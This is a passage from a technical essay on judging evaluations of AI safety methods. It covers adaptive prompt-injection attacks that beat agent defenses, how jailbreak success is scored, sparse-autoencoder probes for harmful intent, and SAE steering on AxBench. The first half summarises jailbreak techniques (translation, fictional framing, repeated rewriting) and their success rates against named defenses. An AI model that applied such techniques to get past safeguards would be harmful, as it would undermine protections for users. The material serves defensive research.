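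The rule still lets developers correct honest mistakes, as TAR's developers did when they retrained on cleaned data. Sabre's developers, by contrast, added and removed parts of the defense.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test and names its targets in advance. They include Progent and CaMeL, which control what an agent does instead of trying to recognize malicious text. Progent is open source and its code can change at any time, so an evaluator should also record the exact release.

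### How the evaluators obtained the 12 defenses

Nasr and colleagues overcame 12 defenses, whose developers could also ask what exactly the attacks had beaten. Results on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro help answer this for seven of the defenses. The standard attack in these results is a fixed text that comes with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents.

| Defense | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
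|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

A copy of a defense needs a positive control, just as an attack does. The obvious one is to check that the copy stops attacks the defense is supposed to stop. The copies of MELON and PIGuard blocked the standard attack every time, so it is hard to argue that the adaptive attack succeeded because the evaluators had built them badly.

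It is less clear whether the objection holds for Spotlighting, a defense that marks parts of the prompt so that the model can tell the user's instructions from other text. Nasr and colleagues implemented it themselves, and their version reduced the standard attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. Spotlighting's developers could fairly ask whether it was implemented as intended, but a defense from early 2024 may also do little for a newer model. Testing the same implementation on the models and attacks from the original Spotlighting paper would help to decide between these explanations.

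The evaluators also wrote their own version of Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A complaint that they reproduced it incorrectly is less likely, because the page they cite is by Sander Schulhoff, one of the evaluators. In the human competition, they ran PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, unaltered. Its developers could question the threshold or the choice of task, but not whether the evaluators tested the right model.

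An objection that the attacks took unrealistic effort would be weak, because on Gemini 2.5 Pro with these seven defenses, the median number of tries before the first success was between 14 and 46, excluding tasks where the attack never succeeded. On another model, Llama 3.3, the attack on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defense worked and 76% of the time without that knowledge. This weakens the objection, which MELON's developers might raise, that a real attacker wouldn't know how their defense works.

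Nasr and colleagues published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They say they informed the companies whose models they used in the competition. None of the defenses' developers appears to have published a reply, so it is unclear which of these objections they would raise.

### A released checkpoint and a retrained copy

One of the 12 defenses was *circuit breakers*, which trains a model to divert its activations when it starts to produce harmful text. The attack succeeded on every request. In describing this experiment, Nasr and colleagues don't say whether they used the checkpoint that the defense's developers released. This could matter because copies of this defense can behave very differently.

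In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) compared the released Llama 3 checkpoint with one they retrained from the official recipe. They used MT-Bench, in which a language model scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10.

| | Undefended model | Released checkpoint | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 6.44 | 7.20 | 6.24 |
| Answers that run on into an imaginary conversation | 0 of 160 | 120 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
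| Average length of first answers, in characters | 1,385 | 2,192 | 1,340 |
| Answers cut off at the length limit | 36 of 160 | 140 of 160 | 34 of 160 |

Wertheizer and colleagues report that the retrained copy scored 0.18 below a separate baseline of 6.42. A small drop like this is normal for safety training, but a gain of 0.76 is not.

The released checkpoint's answers weren't really better. It often failed to stop after answering and wrote further turns of the conversation, which the judge seems to have rewarded as thoroughness. On one programming question, the undefended model and the released checkpoint gave the same code, but the undefended model got 5 points and the released checkpoint, which added praise for its own answer, got 9. A wrong setting for the marker that ends a turn probably caused the failure to stop, though Wertheizer and colleagues didn't confirm this by retraining with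 that setting.

The retrained copy is open to objections too. Wertheizer and colleagues trained it on the same data split they used for all the older defenses in their comparison. On 1,320 harmless requests that sound sensitive, 77.1% of its answers were gibberish. They cite this figure in favor of their own defense, AnchorRep, which produced no gibberish. The developers of circuit breakers could reply that the retraining went wrong. Running the released checkpoint on the same 1,320 requests would help check this.

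Even the official recipe can be ambiguous, because a defense's code and paper can give different settings. For another older defense, CRL, the default settings in the official code turned every harmless answer from one model into gibberish. Wertheizer and colleagues switched to the settings in the CRL paper, which reduced the share of gibberish answers to 34%.

Whether to test the released checkpoint or a retrained copy depends on the claim. If the developers claim that their released model resists jailbreaks, or a company wants to use that model, the evaluator should test the released checkpoint, including its faulty stopping. If the claim is that the training procedure will protect other models, the evaluator has to retrain, because one checkpoint can't show whether the procedure works reliably. It is best to test both copies when both exist. The developers can't blame the copy if the results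 agree, and a difference means the recipe leaves out something that affects the result.

The retrained copy also resisted all 2,000 attack prompts that Wertheizer and colleagues tried, whereas the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time. Most of the 2,000 prompts had been optimized against other models, so the difference may be due to either the attacks or the copies. Running the adaptive attack on both the released and the retrained model would distinguish between these explanations.

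### What counts as a success, and after how many tries

Wertheizer and colleagues count a gibberish answer as a failed attack, which is sensible because gibberish doesn't help the attacker. If every answer except a refusal counted as a successful attack, a defense that works by making harmful answers incoherent would be scored as failing whenever it did so.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much such choices matter. They ran eight attacks with 50 harmful requests on three small open-weight models and scored the answers in three ways:

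- Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals.
- A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score.
- A language model judge checks whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. An answer that isn't a refusal succeeds if the two ratings add up to more than 6.

Averaged over the eight attacks, the success rate was 68.3% by keyword matching, 20.0% by the classifier and 26.8% by the judge. Translating requests into less common languages was the most successful attack by keyword matching, at 96.0%, but the least successful by the judge, at 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

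Neither of the stricter methods was stricter in every case. An attack that wraps requests in a fictional scenario never succeeded according to the classifier, but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the judge. An evaluator who doubts the criterion therefore has to score the saved answers again, because adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for it.

Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional scenario succeeded on 32% with one answer per request. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five answers per request, rewriting fell to 16% and the scenario rose to 66%. The researchers also cut the number of separate searches for rewriting from five to one, which may explain part of its drop.

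The scenario's rise is smaller than simple probability would suggest. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each try, five tries would succeed for

$$1-0.68^5\approx 85\%$$

of requests instead of 66%. Some requests are probably much harder than others, so an evaluator can't work out the result for many tries from the result for one. The extra tries have to be run.

Even unaltered requests succeed if someone repeats them often enough, as Chouldechova and colleagues had also found. With one try each, none of the 50 requests succeeded on Llama 2 by any of the three scoring methods. With 100 tries each, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the judge. The researchers put it at 42% after an informal reading.

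More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then after 100 tries it will report a success for

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A person should read the answers behind the reported successes before anyone concludes that the defense failed.

The study is small. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment or check the judge against independent human labels, so the exact percentages could easily change. But the largest gaps, such as 96.0% versus 2.7%, are too wide to be due to chance.

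How many tries a defense must withstand depends on where the model runs. If a company suspends an account after ten suspicious requests, the defense's developers can reasonably claim protection against ten tries per account, provided they state that limit and consider attackers who open several accounts. But someone who has downloaded the weights can try as often as they like.

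## Probing: checking whether the task tested the claim

Sometimes both sides agree about the code, settings and version, but the proponents object that the evaluator chose the wrong task. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because the same task will give the same result. Someone has to work out how a good version of the method would have scored on that task. The best-documented case concerns probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and the evaluators were also leading proponents of SAEs.

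### DeepMind's test of its own tool

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, where they had helped build Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so they couldn't check directly whether SAE features match those concepts. They instead tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants to do harm, and reported the results in March 2025.

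The researchers picked this task because they expected SAEs to do well on it. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can learn accidental patterns in the training data. A *sparse probe* uses only a few SAE features. If each feature represents one concept, a few of them should capture harmful intent without the accidental patterns. The sparse probe should then work better on *out-of-distribution* data, which differ in kind from the training data.

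The team put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and others inside harmless instructions, such as an instruction to count the words in the request. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the probes' training data.

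The team scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A sparse probe using about 20 features could, and it did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But its score fell more than the ordinary probe's when the kind of prompt changed, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

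### The objections the team tested first

After the first disappointing results, Smith and colleagues looked for ways in which they might have treated SAEs unfairly.

| Possible objection | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The SAEs learned from the wrong text | Retraining from scratch on chats, and fine-tuning the existing SAEs on chats | Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap |
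| The fine-tuning was poor | Other starting points, resetting some features, adding the probe's training prompts | No clear difference |
| The probe used the wrong tokens | Each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, or its value at one fixed token | The highest value did slightly better |
| The probe had too few features | Every size from 1 to 50 features | Most of the gap closed from 5 features on, but a small one remained |
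| The probe had the wrong features | Choosing those that differ most between harmful and harmless prompts, or letting a regression choose | Similar results |

The complaint about training text was reasonable. The original SAEs were trained on a chat model's activations, but on ordinary text formatted as user prompts instead of real conversations, so they could easily have missed features that matter only in chats. Correcting this improved single-feature probes a good deal, and the best of them came close to the ordinary probe in some cases, but none matched it.

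The lack of difference between the other variants is weaker evidence. Smith and colleagues suspect that their setup was too noisy to show small effects, so resetting features, for example, might help a little. But for the objection to succeed, one of these choices would have to close the remaining gap, and none came near doing so.

The comparison was still unfair to the SAEs in one way, because the ordinary probe benefited from data they had helped clean. When the team looked at which SAE features best separated the two groups of prompts in an early version of the data, they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed this and other formatting differences. Without the SAEs, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned those differences and done worse out of distribution.

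So the baseline benefited from the method it was being compared with. A simpler tool might have helped as much, because other researchers have found such faults by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe responds to most strongly. Training both kinds of probe on the uncleaned data would show how much the cleaning mattered. It would also test the more modest claim that SAEs are good for inspecting datasets.

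### Would a perfect sparse autoencoder have won?

Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, wrote that it had tested two early hopes for SAEs: that each feature would represent a concept crisply, and that the features together would account for everything in the activations. An SAE like that, he thought, should have done better. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

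1. Imagine an SAE that splits activations perfectly into understandable features, with nothing missing.
2. Sparse probes on this SAE might still not generalize much better than ordinary probes.
3. A disappointing result on this task therefore doesn't show that real SAEs are far from perfect.
4. The task tests a different idea, that classifiers generalize better if they rely on a few sensible concepts. If that idea is wrong, the result counts against interpretability in general more than against SAEs.

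Marks still valued the experiments because he thought the idea in step 4 might have been true, but he objected to what the team concluded from them.

Nanda didn't directly dispute step 2. He replied that he had lowered his opinion of SAEs because other attempts to use them had failed, they had known defects such as missing features, and their few successes seemed niche or contrived. He added that a tool should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a close second place, but a clear gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts.

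The scores support Marks's second step more strongly than he claimed. The ordinary probe scored 0.999 out of distribution, so even a perfect score from SAEs would have beaten it by only 0.001, which is not a useful margin. A harder task, on which the ordinary probe made real mistakes, would have left room for SAEs to do better.

But step 3 doesn't follow for every part of the study. Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE. A perfect SAE would rebuild them exactly, so these probes would score the same as probes on the originals. The out-of-distribution score fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with fine-tuned ones, while it fell by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt. This shows that the SAEs lost something the ordinary probes needed. Marks's argument doesn't apply to this experiment, because the result doesn't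 depend on whether a few concepts are enough.

After their evaluation, Smith and colleagues came to doubt their own prediction, writing that in hindsight they are much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat linear probes out of distribution. They list several explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the SAEs may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real ones, so that making a probe sparse would not favor the real ones. Better training could fix poorly learned or missing concepts, but not the other two problems.

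#### Building the perfect version

Researchers can't build a perfect SAE for a real language model, but they can build one for artificial activations generated from features they chose themselves, and use it to check claims about perfect SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features, some of which tend to occur together or depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". They measured how well single features were detected using F1, which is 1 if a classifier finds every case with no false alarms. Ordinary probes averaged 0.974, and the best SAEs reached about 0.88.

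A perfect SAE would score 1 here, because its features would be active exactly when the true ones are. It would beat the ordinary probes by only 0.026, whereas the real SAEs lost to them by about 0.09. In this setting, Marks is right that even a perfect SAE would gain very little, and Nanda is right that a clear loss is a sign that the SAE is imperfect. The result also weakens another common defense of SAEs, that real models may not represent concepts as simple directions in their activations, because the artificial features are simple directions by design and the SAEs still did worse.

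All these tests probed for features that the artificial model had. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) also tested concepts outside what the SAEs could represent. When a concept was at least partly built from features an SAE could represent, sparse-probing scores rose with the SAE's true quality, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. For concepts entirely outside that range, the correlations were between −0.41 and 0.23, so a low score was little evidence about the SAE's quality. Nobody knows which kind of concept harmful intent is, and whether DeepMind's result reflects badly on its SAEs depends partly on the answer.

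Chanin also tested a perfect SAE on SCR, a benchmark that measures whether removing certain features eliminates a classifier's learned bias. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Marks's general worry is therefore justified, since a perfect SAE can score worse than imperfect ones on some tasks. Evaluators who can build an artificial test like this should run it first. It is a positive control for the task, as planted successes are for an attack.

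SCR derives from a method that Marks helped develop. In the original method, a person looks at the features a classifier uses and removes the irrelevant ones, such as gender in a classifier meant to recognize professions. Marks considers this a fair test for SAEs because the person contributes understanding that the training labels don't contain. He also concedes that deleting gendered words works well on the same task, which makes his own success less impressive. This counts in his favor because he is applying the same standard to good results as to bad ones. But he admits that he had shared his views about suitable tasks mostly in private comments and messages, so the DeepMind team could hardly have known them all beforehand.

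A reader of the study suggested a different task: predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. SAEs are supposed to find the model's own concepts, and its concept of harm may differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. The model's own concept is the relevant one for predicting its behavior.

#### How far several failures add up

Nanda's appeal to several failures is reasonable even if Marks is right about each one. Suppose good SAEs would lose a task like this 60% of the time and bad ones 95% of the time. If we start out 50% confident that the SAEs are good, one loss lowers our confidence to 39%, and three independent losses lower it to 20%. The real failures are less independent, because Kantamneni's study of SAE probes, described below, also used Gemma Scope, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies.

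The DeepMind result is strong evidence that sparse probes on these SAEs don't detect harmful intent more robustly than ordinary probes. It is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts, and it hardly bears on whether they help people discover concepts nobody was looking for. The team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority but kept them as a tool for exploration.

### Did the task or the pooling make the difference?

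An accidentally bad choice of task is harder to blame for a result across many tasks than for a result on one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, including one on whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page. They concentrated on conditions that make it hard to train an ordinary probe: few examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

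Their comparison measured what SAEs add to existing methods. For each dataset, they trained several ordinary classifiers, picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and picked again. If SAE probes were sometimes the right choice, the test score should have gone up. It didn't improve consistently in any of the four conditions.

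The design addresses the complaint that an evaluator picked one unsuitable task, but not every complaint about settings. All the tasks used activations from the same layer. If the model represents some concept neatly only at another layer, a sparse probe loses more performance than an ordinary one, which can combine many weak signals. Repeating the selection over several layers would address this problem.

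Researchers at Anthropic had meanwhile found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology. They used *max-pooling*, which takes the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the prompt, so a dangerous phrase in the middle of a long prompt still counts even if the last token's activations hardly reflect it. Either biology suits SAEs better than the other tasks do, or the advantage came from the pooling.

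Kantamneni and colleagues partly separated these explanations. SAE probes won 2.2% of comparisons against ordinary probes on the last token, and 19.6% once the SAE probes used max-pooling. But max-pooling gave the SAE probes information from the whole prompt, while the baseline probes still used only the last token. When the researchers gave the baseline access to the whole prompt too, using a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, eliminating about 60% of the apparent gain from pooling.

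This is consistent with the DeepMind results, where max-pooling helped only slightly, probably because the model had already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at the token that ends the user's message. Biology prompts may spread the evidence more widely. So the task seems to determine how much pooling can help, and the choice of baseline determines whether the improvement is attributed to SAEs. Running the token-weighting probe on Anthropic's biology data could confirm this. If the SAE probes still did better, their advantage on that data would be real, and a claim limited to similar tasks would hold.

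### Random baselines and known features

An SAE whose probes do well on familiar data may still not have found meaningful concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. They froze either the first half of the SAE (the encoder) or the second half (the decoder, which holds a direction for each feature) at random values and trained the rest. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to stay close to their random starting points.

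They report that the random versions match trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model can describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output. Fuller results for one type of SAE, on layer 12 of the small model Gemma-2-2B, are less uniform:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
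|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing accuracy, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No single random version matches the trained SAE on every task. The one that does best at probing is poor at editing, and the one that edits as well as the trained SAE is worse at probing. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of one-feature probing. "Match" is therefore too strong, although the random versions come uncomfortably close. Guessing scores 0.50, so the frozen decoder gets 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over chance ($0.192/0.221$). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with 73,728 features, some will line up with almost any concept by luck.

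The probing test may be too imprecise for this comparison. Chanin ran the same test five times on one SAE, for the same model and layer, and calculated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. The gap here is 0.029. A newer version of the test, which uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni's study, needs a difference of only 0.004. Running the random versions through it would take little effort and would show how much of the SAEs' performance comes from what they learned.

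Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal, but other work limits the conclusion. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Makelov and colleagues, in which an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs at controlling the part of a model that works out who receives something in a sentence. *SAE-Audit* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a test of naming features, where trained features scored higher than random directions on every measure. That comparison is easier for trained features, because the random directions had no trained part, whereas Korznikov's frozen decoders came with a trained encoder.

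Scores for feature descriptions deserve particular suspicion. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often get similar scores whether the language model they analyze is trained or has random weights. A proponent who cites a high score of this kind as proof that SAEs find a model's concepts is open to the complaint Marks made about probing, that the test doesn't distinguish success from failure.

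#### A claim that became narrower

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, two leading types of SAE recovered only 7% and 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Their reconstructions still captured 71% of the variation in the data, so an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the features behind them.

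The February abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recover only 9% of true features. That was too broad, because TopK, an older and simpler type, recovered 43%. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version accordingly reports that three of four types recover 7 to 9%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while the two leading types found 3 out of 3,200. TopK's success is a positive control. It shows that the features were recoverable in that setting, so the task doesn't explain why the other types failed.

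The results also depend on the SAEs' settings. On the *SynthSAEBench* data, Korznikov and colleagues ran each SAE with either 20 or 100 features active at a time. Using 100 instead of 20 raised TopK's average similarity to the true features from 0.64 to 0.83, and that of another type, BatchTopK, from 0.32 to 0.49. Proponents of BatchTopK could fairly ask for a wider search of settings, but they would need to predict a large improvement, since BatchTopK's higher score was still below TopK's lower one.

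### An earlier dispute: finding knowledge without labels

Years before the SAE study, another argument about probes turned on whether good scores had tested the claim. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a probe that learns what a model takes to be true without any labeled answers. The method turns each question into two statements, one answering yes ($x^+$) and one answering no ($x^-$). If the probe's outputs $p$ are probabilities of truth, they should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training therefore minimizes

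$$\big(p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big)^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The probe often answered questions accurately, which seemed to show that it had found the model's knowledge. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that properties unrelated to truth can satisfy the same formula. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed". A probe that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no after "banana", and the reverse after "shed", gets a perfect score of zero regardless of what the questions are about. In the paper's experiments, probes did learn to detect such irrelevant words, and sometimes learned the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt.

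Proponents can't answer the mathematical part of this criticism with better settings, because the formula gives the "banana" probe the best possible score. They can only argue that truth will usually be easier to find than other properties with that score, or add something to the method. Burns had already acknowledged that a model might represent both what people believe and what it believes itself, and hoped that only a few properties would behave like truth, so that researchers could tell them apart. The "banana" result makes that harder to hope for, because every way of dividing questions into two groups gives a property that behaves this way.

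In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) instead created a new version of the method by adding a step the original lacked. It first groups similar activations and removes the differences between the groups, so that an irrelevant word has less influence on the probe. This made the probes better at finding the intended answers despite such distractions. They say the new version still doesn't separate what a model knows from what a character it is imitating would believe.

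## Steering: measuring how much a better implementation changes the result

When proponents of a method repeat a failed test and get a better score, they have usually changed several things at once, so the improvement may not come from fixing the error they attribute to the evaluator. In the dispute over AxBench, the benchmark on which SAE features steered badly, the proponents published enough numbers to calculate how much of the improvement their explanation accounts for.

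### How AxBench scores a method

Wu and colleagues released AxBench in January 2025. It covers two layers in each of two Gemma-2 chat models, which have 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each of the four model-layer pairs, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that should match it. A method has to get the concept into the model's answers to ordinary, unrelated requests.

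A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept ($c$), addressing the request ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

which is 0 if any rating is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of such ratings. With a feature for China turned up, a Gemma model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. The judge gave the answer 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance to the request, so its overall score was 0. With a dinosaur feature turned up, the model suggested names such as "Dino Academy" for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. That answer got 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5.

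| Method | How it steers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of added weights on texts with the concept | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns from labeled examples a direction that both detects the concept and steers toward it | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
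| SAE | Raises the feature whose published label is the concept | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Raises the feature that best detects the concept in labeled examples | 0.157 |

Wu and colleagues warned that poor feature labels might be limiting SAEs' performance. They tried to choose features better with SAE-A, but it didn't help. Because they had already tried the obvious remedy, they are harder to accuse of carelessness. But SAE-A has the same weakness as the published labels, since both are based on the text that activates a feature and ignore how the feature affects the model's output.

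What activates a feature can be quite different from what the feature makes the model more likely to write. *From Input to Output* examined 215 features that had good descriptions of both, and the two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features. One feature responds to words about currency but makes the model more likely to write "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Anyone who used it to steer toward currency would probably get text about countries and a low concept rating.

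A feature that is easy to interpret isn't necessarily good for steering either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how interpretable they were with how well they steered on AxBench's scale. The rank correlation was 0.298. If we pick two of these SAEs at random, the more interpretable one steers better only about 65% of the time.

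### Choosing features by what they do to the output

Arad and colleagues replied in May 2025 that AxBench had used many features that can't steer. Their rule for finding better ones gives each feature an *output score*:

1. Compare the feature's direction with every token in the model's vocabulary, and list the 20 tokens it should promote most.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up strongly.
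3. Find the token from the list that the model now ranks highest as the next token. Record its probability $p_1$ and its rank $r_1$ among all $V$ tokens.
4. Do the same without steering to get $p_0$ and $r_0$, and compute

$$\Big(1-\frac{r_1}{V}\Big)p_1-\Big(1-\frac{r_0}{V}\Big)p_0.$$

The vocabulary is so large that a token's exact rank hardly matters if it is near the top. On a neutral prompt the second term is usually close to zero, so the output score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the best of the 20 tokens. The hair feature from the first section scores 0.81. A feature for the word "primary" scores 0.000005, and when Arad and colleagues turned it up high, the model repeated "school" as if continuing the phrase "primary school".

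The output score needs no labeled examples and takes about six seconds per feature on one GPU. In the paper's own steering test, removing features with output scores below 0.9 roughly doubled the average success, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. However, that test counts how often the 20 listed tokens appear in the model's text, and the output score measures how strongly the feature promotes those same tokens, so some agreement is unsurprising. AxBench is a better test of the idea because its judge looks for the concept itself.

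### Splitting the gain in two

Arad and colleagues ran the 9-billion-weight model on AxBench's concepts, with and without the filter. They report a nearly threefold improvement in SAE steering.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
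| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The second row makes it possible to check the explanation. Write $R$ for the reported score, $U$ for the unfiltered rerun and $F$ for the filtered score. The share of the rise that came before any filtering is

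$$\frac{U-R}{F-R}.$$

This share is $0.247/0.330\approx 75\%$ at layer 31 and $0.102/0.355\approx 29\%$ at layer 20. Most of the improvement at layer 31 therefore does not come from choosing the right features. Filtering raised the score to 1.9 times that of their own unfiltered rerun at layer 20, and to 1.2 times at layer 31.

The same problem affects the comparison with other methods. Arad and colleagues conclude that careful feature selection can close most of the gap between SAEs and supervised methods. But at layer 31, the rerun had already closed 95% of the reported gap to ReFT-r1 without filtering. They didn't rerun ReFT-r1, so whatever raised the unfiltered SAEs' score from 0.140 to 0.387 might have raised ReFT-r1's too. At layer 20, they describe the filtered score as 90.7% of the best representation-based method's. It is 90.7% of LoRA's score (0.602) but 87% of ReFT-r1's (0.630).

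### Why was the unfiltered rerun so much higher?

Arad and colleagues noticed that their unfiltered scores were higher than the published ones and suggested two reasons. Wu and colleagues hadn't released the requests they used, so the two samples may have differed, and language model judges give unstable scores.

Chance can't explain a gap this large at layer 31. Scores run from 0 to 2, so with 500 concepts and an average of 0.387, the standard error is at most

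$$\sqrt{\frac{0.387\times(2-0.387)}{500}}\approx 0.035.$$

For the reported average of 0.140 it is at most 0.023. The difference between the two averages is nearly six times the largest standard error it could have, provided that each concept's requests are a separate random sample. The gap must come mainly from some systematic difference between the two tests, and there are several:

| | AxBench | Arad and colleagues | Likely effect on the SAE score |
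|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Unknown |
| Requests | All from one general collection, AlpacaEval | General requests, math problems or coding requests, depending on the concept | Unknown |
| Combining ratings | Harmonic mean for each answer, then the average | Average of each rating, then the harmonic mean | Raises it or leaves it unchanged |
| Choosing the strength | Highest score from the judge | Most listed tokens relative to how improbable the text is | Probably lowers it |

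Changing the order in which the ratings are combined can change the score a lot. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the request ($c=2$, $i=0$, $f=2$), and another answers the request but leaves out the concept ($c=0$, $i=2$, $f=2$). AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings before averaging across answers, so both answers score 0 and the average is 0. If we average the ratings first, we get $c=1$, $i=1$ and $f=2$, for a score of 1.2, although neither answer both included the concept and answered the request. The harmonic mean is concave, so averaging first can never lower the score. It helps erratic methods most and makes no difference to a method that gets the same ratings every time. This could inflate the scores of SAEs relative to baselines that kept the old rule. Anyone with the individual ratings could recompute the scores under AxBench's rule in minutes.

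The rule for choosing the steering strength probably shifts the result in the other direction. *From Input to Output* tested both rules on the same generated texts from the smaller Gemma model. Arad's rule averaged 0.105 and AxBench's averaged 0.140. Some of that difference is unavoidable because AxBench's rule uses the judge's score to choose the strength, and that score is also the final measure.

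The same experiment suggests that a new sample of requests matters little. The team ran AxBench's official code with its own sample and got 0.140 without a filter, close to the published 0.151 for that model and layer. If this carries over to the larger model, the judge and the way of combining ratings are the most likely explanations. Arad and colleagues mention the judge's instability but don't list the switch to a different judge as a possible reason.

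### How many concepts survived the filter?

Arad and colleagues don't say how many of the 500 concepts at each layer passed the filter. In their random sample of features from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. But output scores tend to be higher in later layers, so we can't infer from this how many concepts remained at layers 20 and 31. At layer 20 the score fell from 0.373 to 0.338 as the threshold rose to 0.01, then jumped to 0.546 at 0.1. The jump could be a real effect of strict filtering, or it could be noise if few concepts survived.

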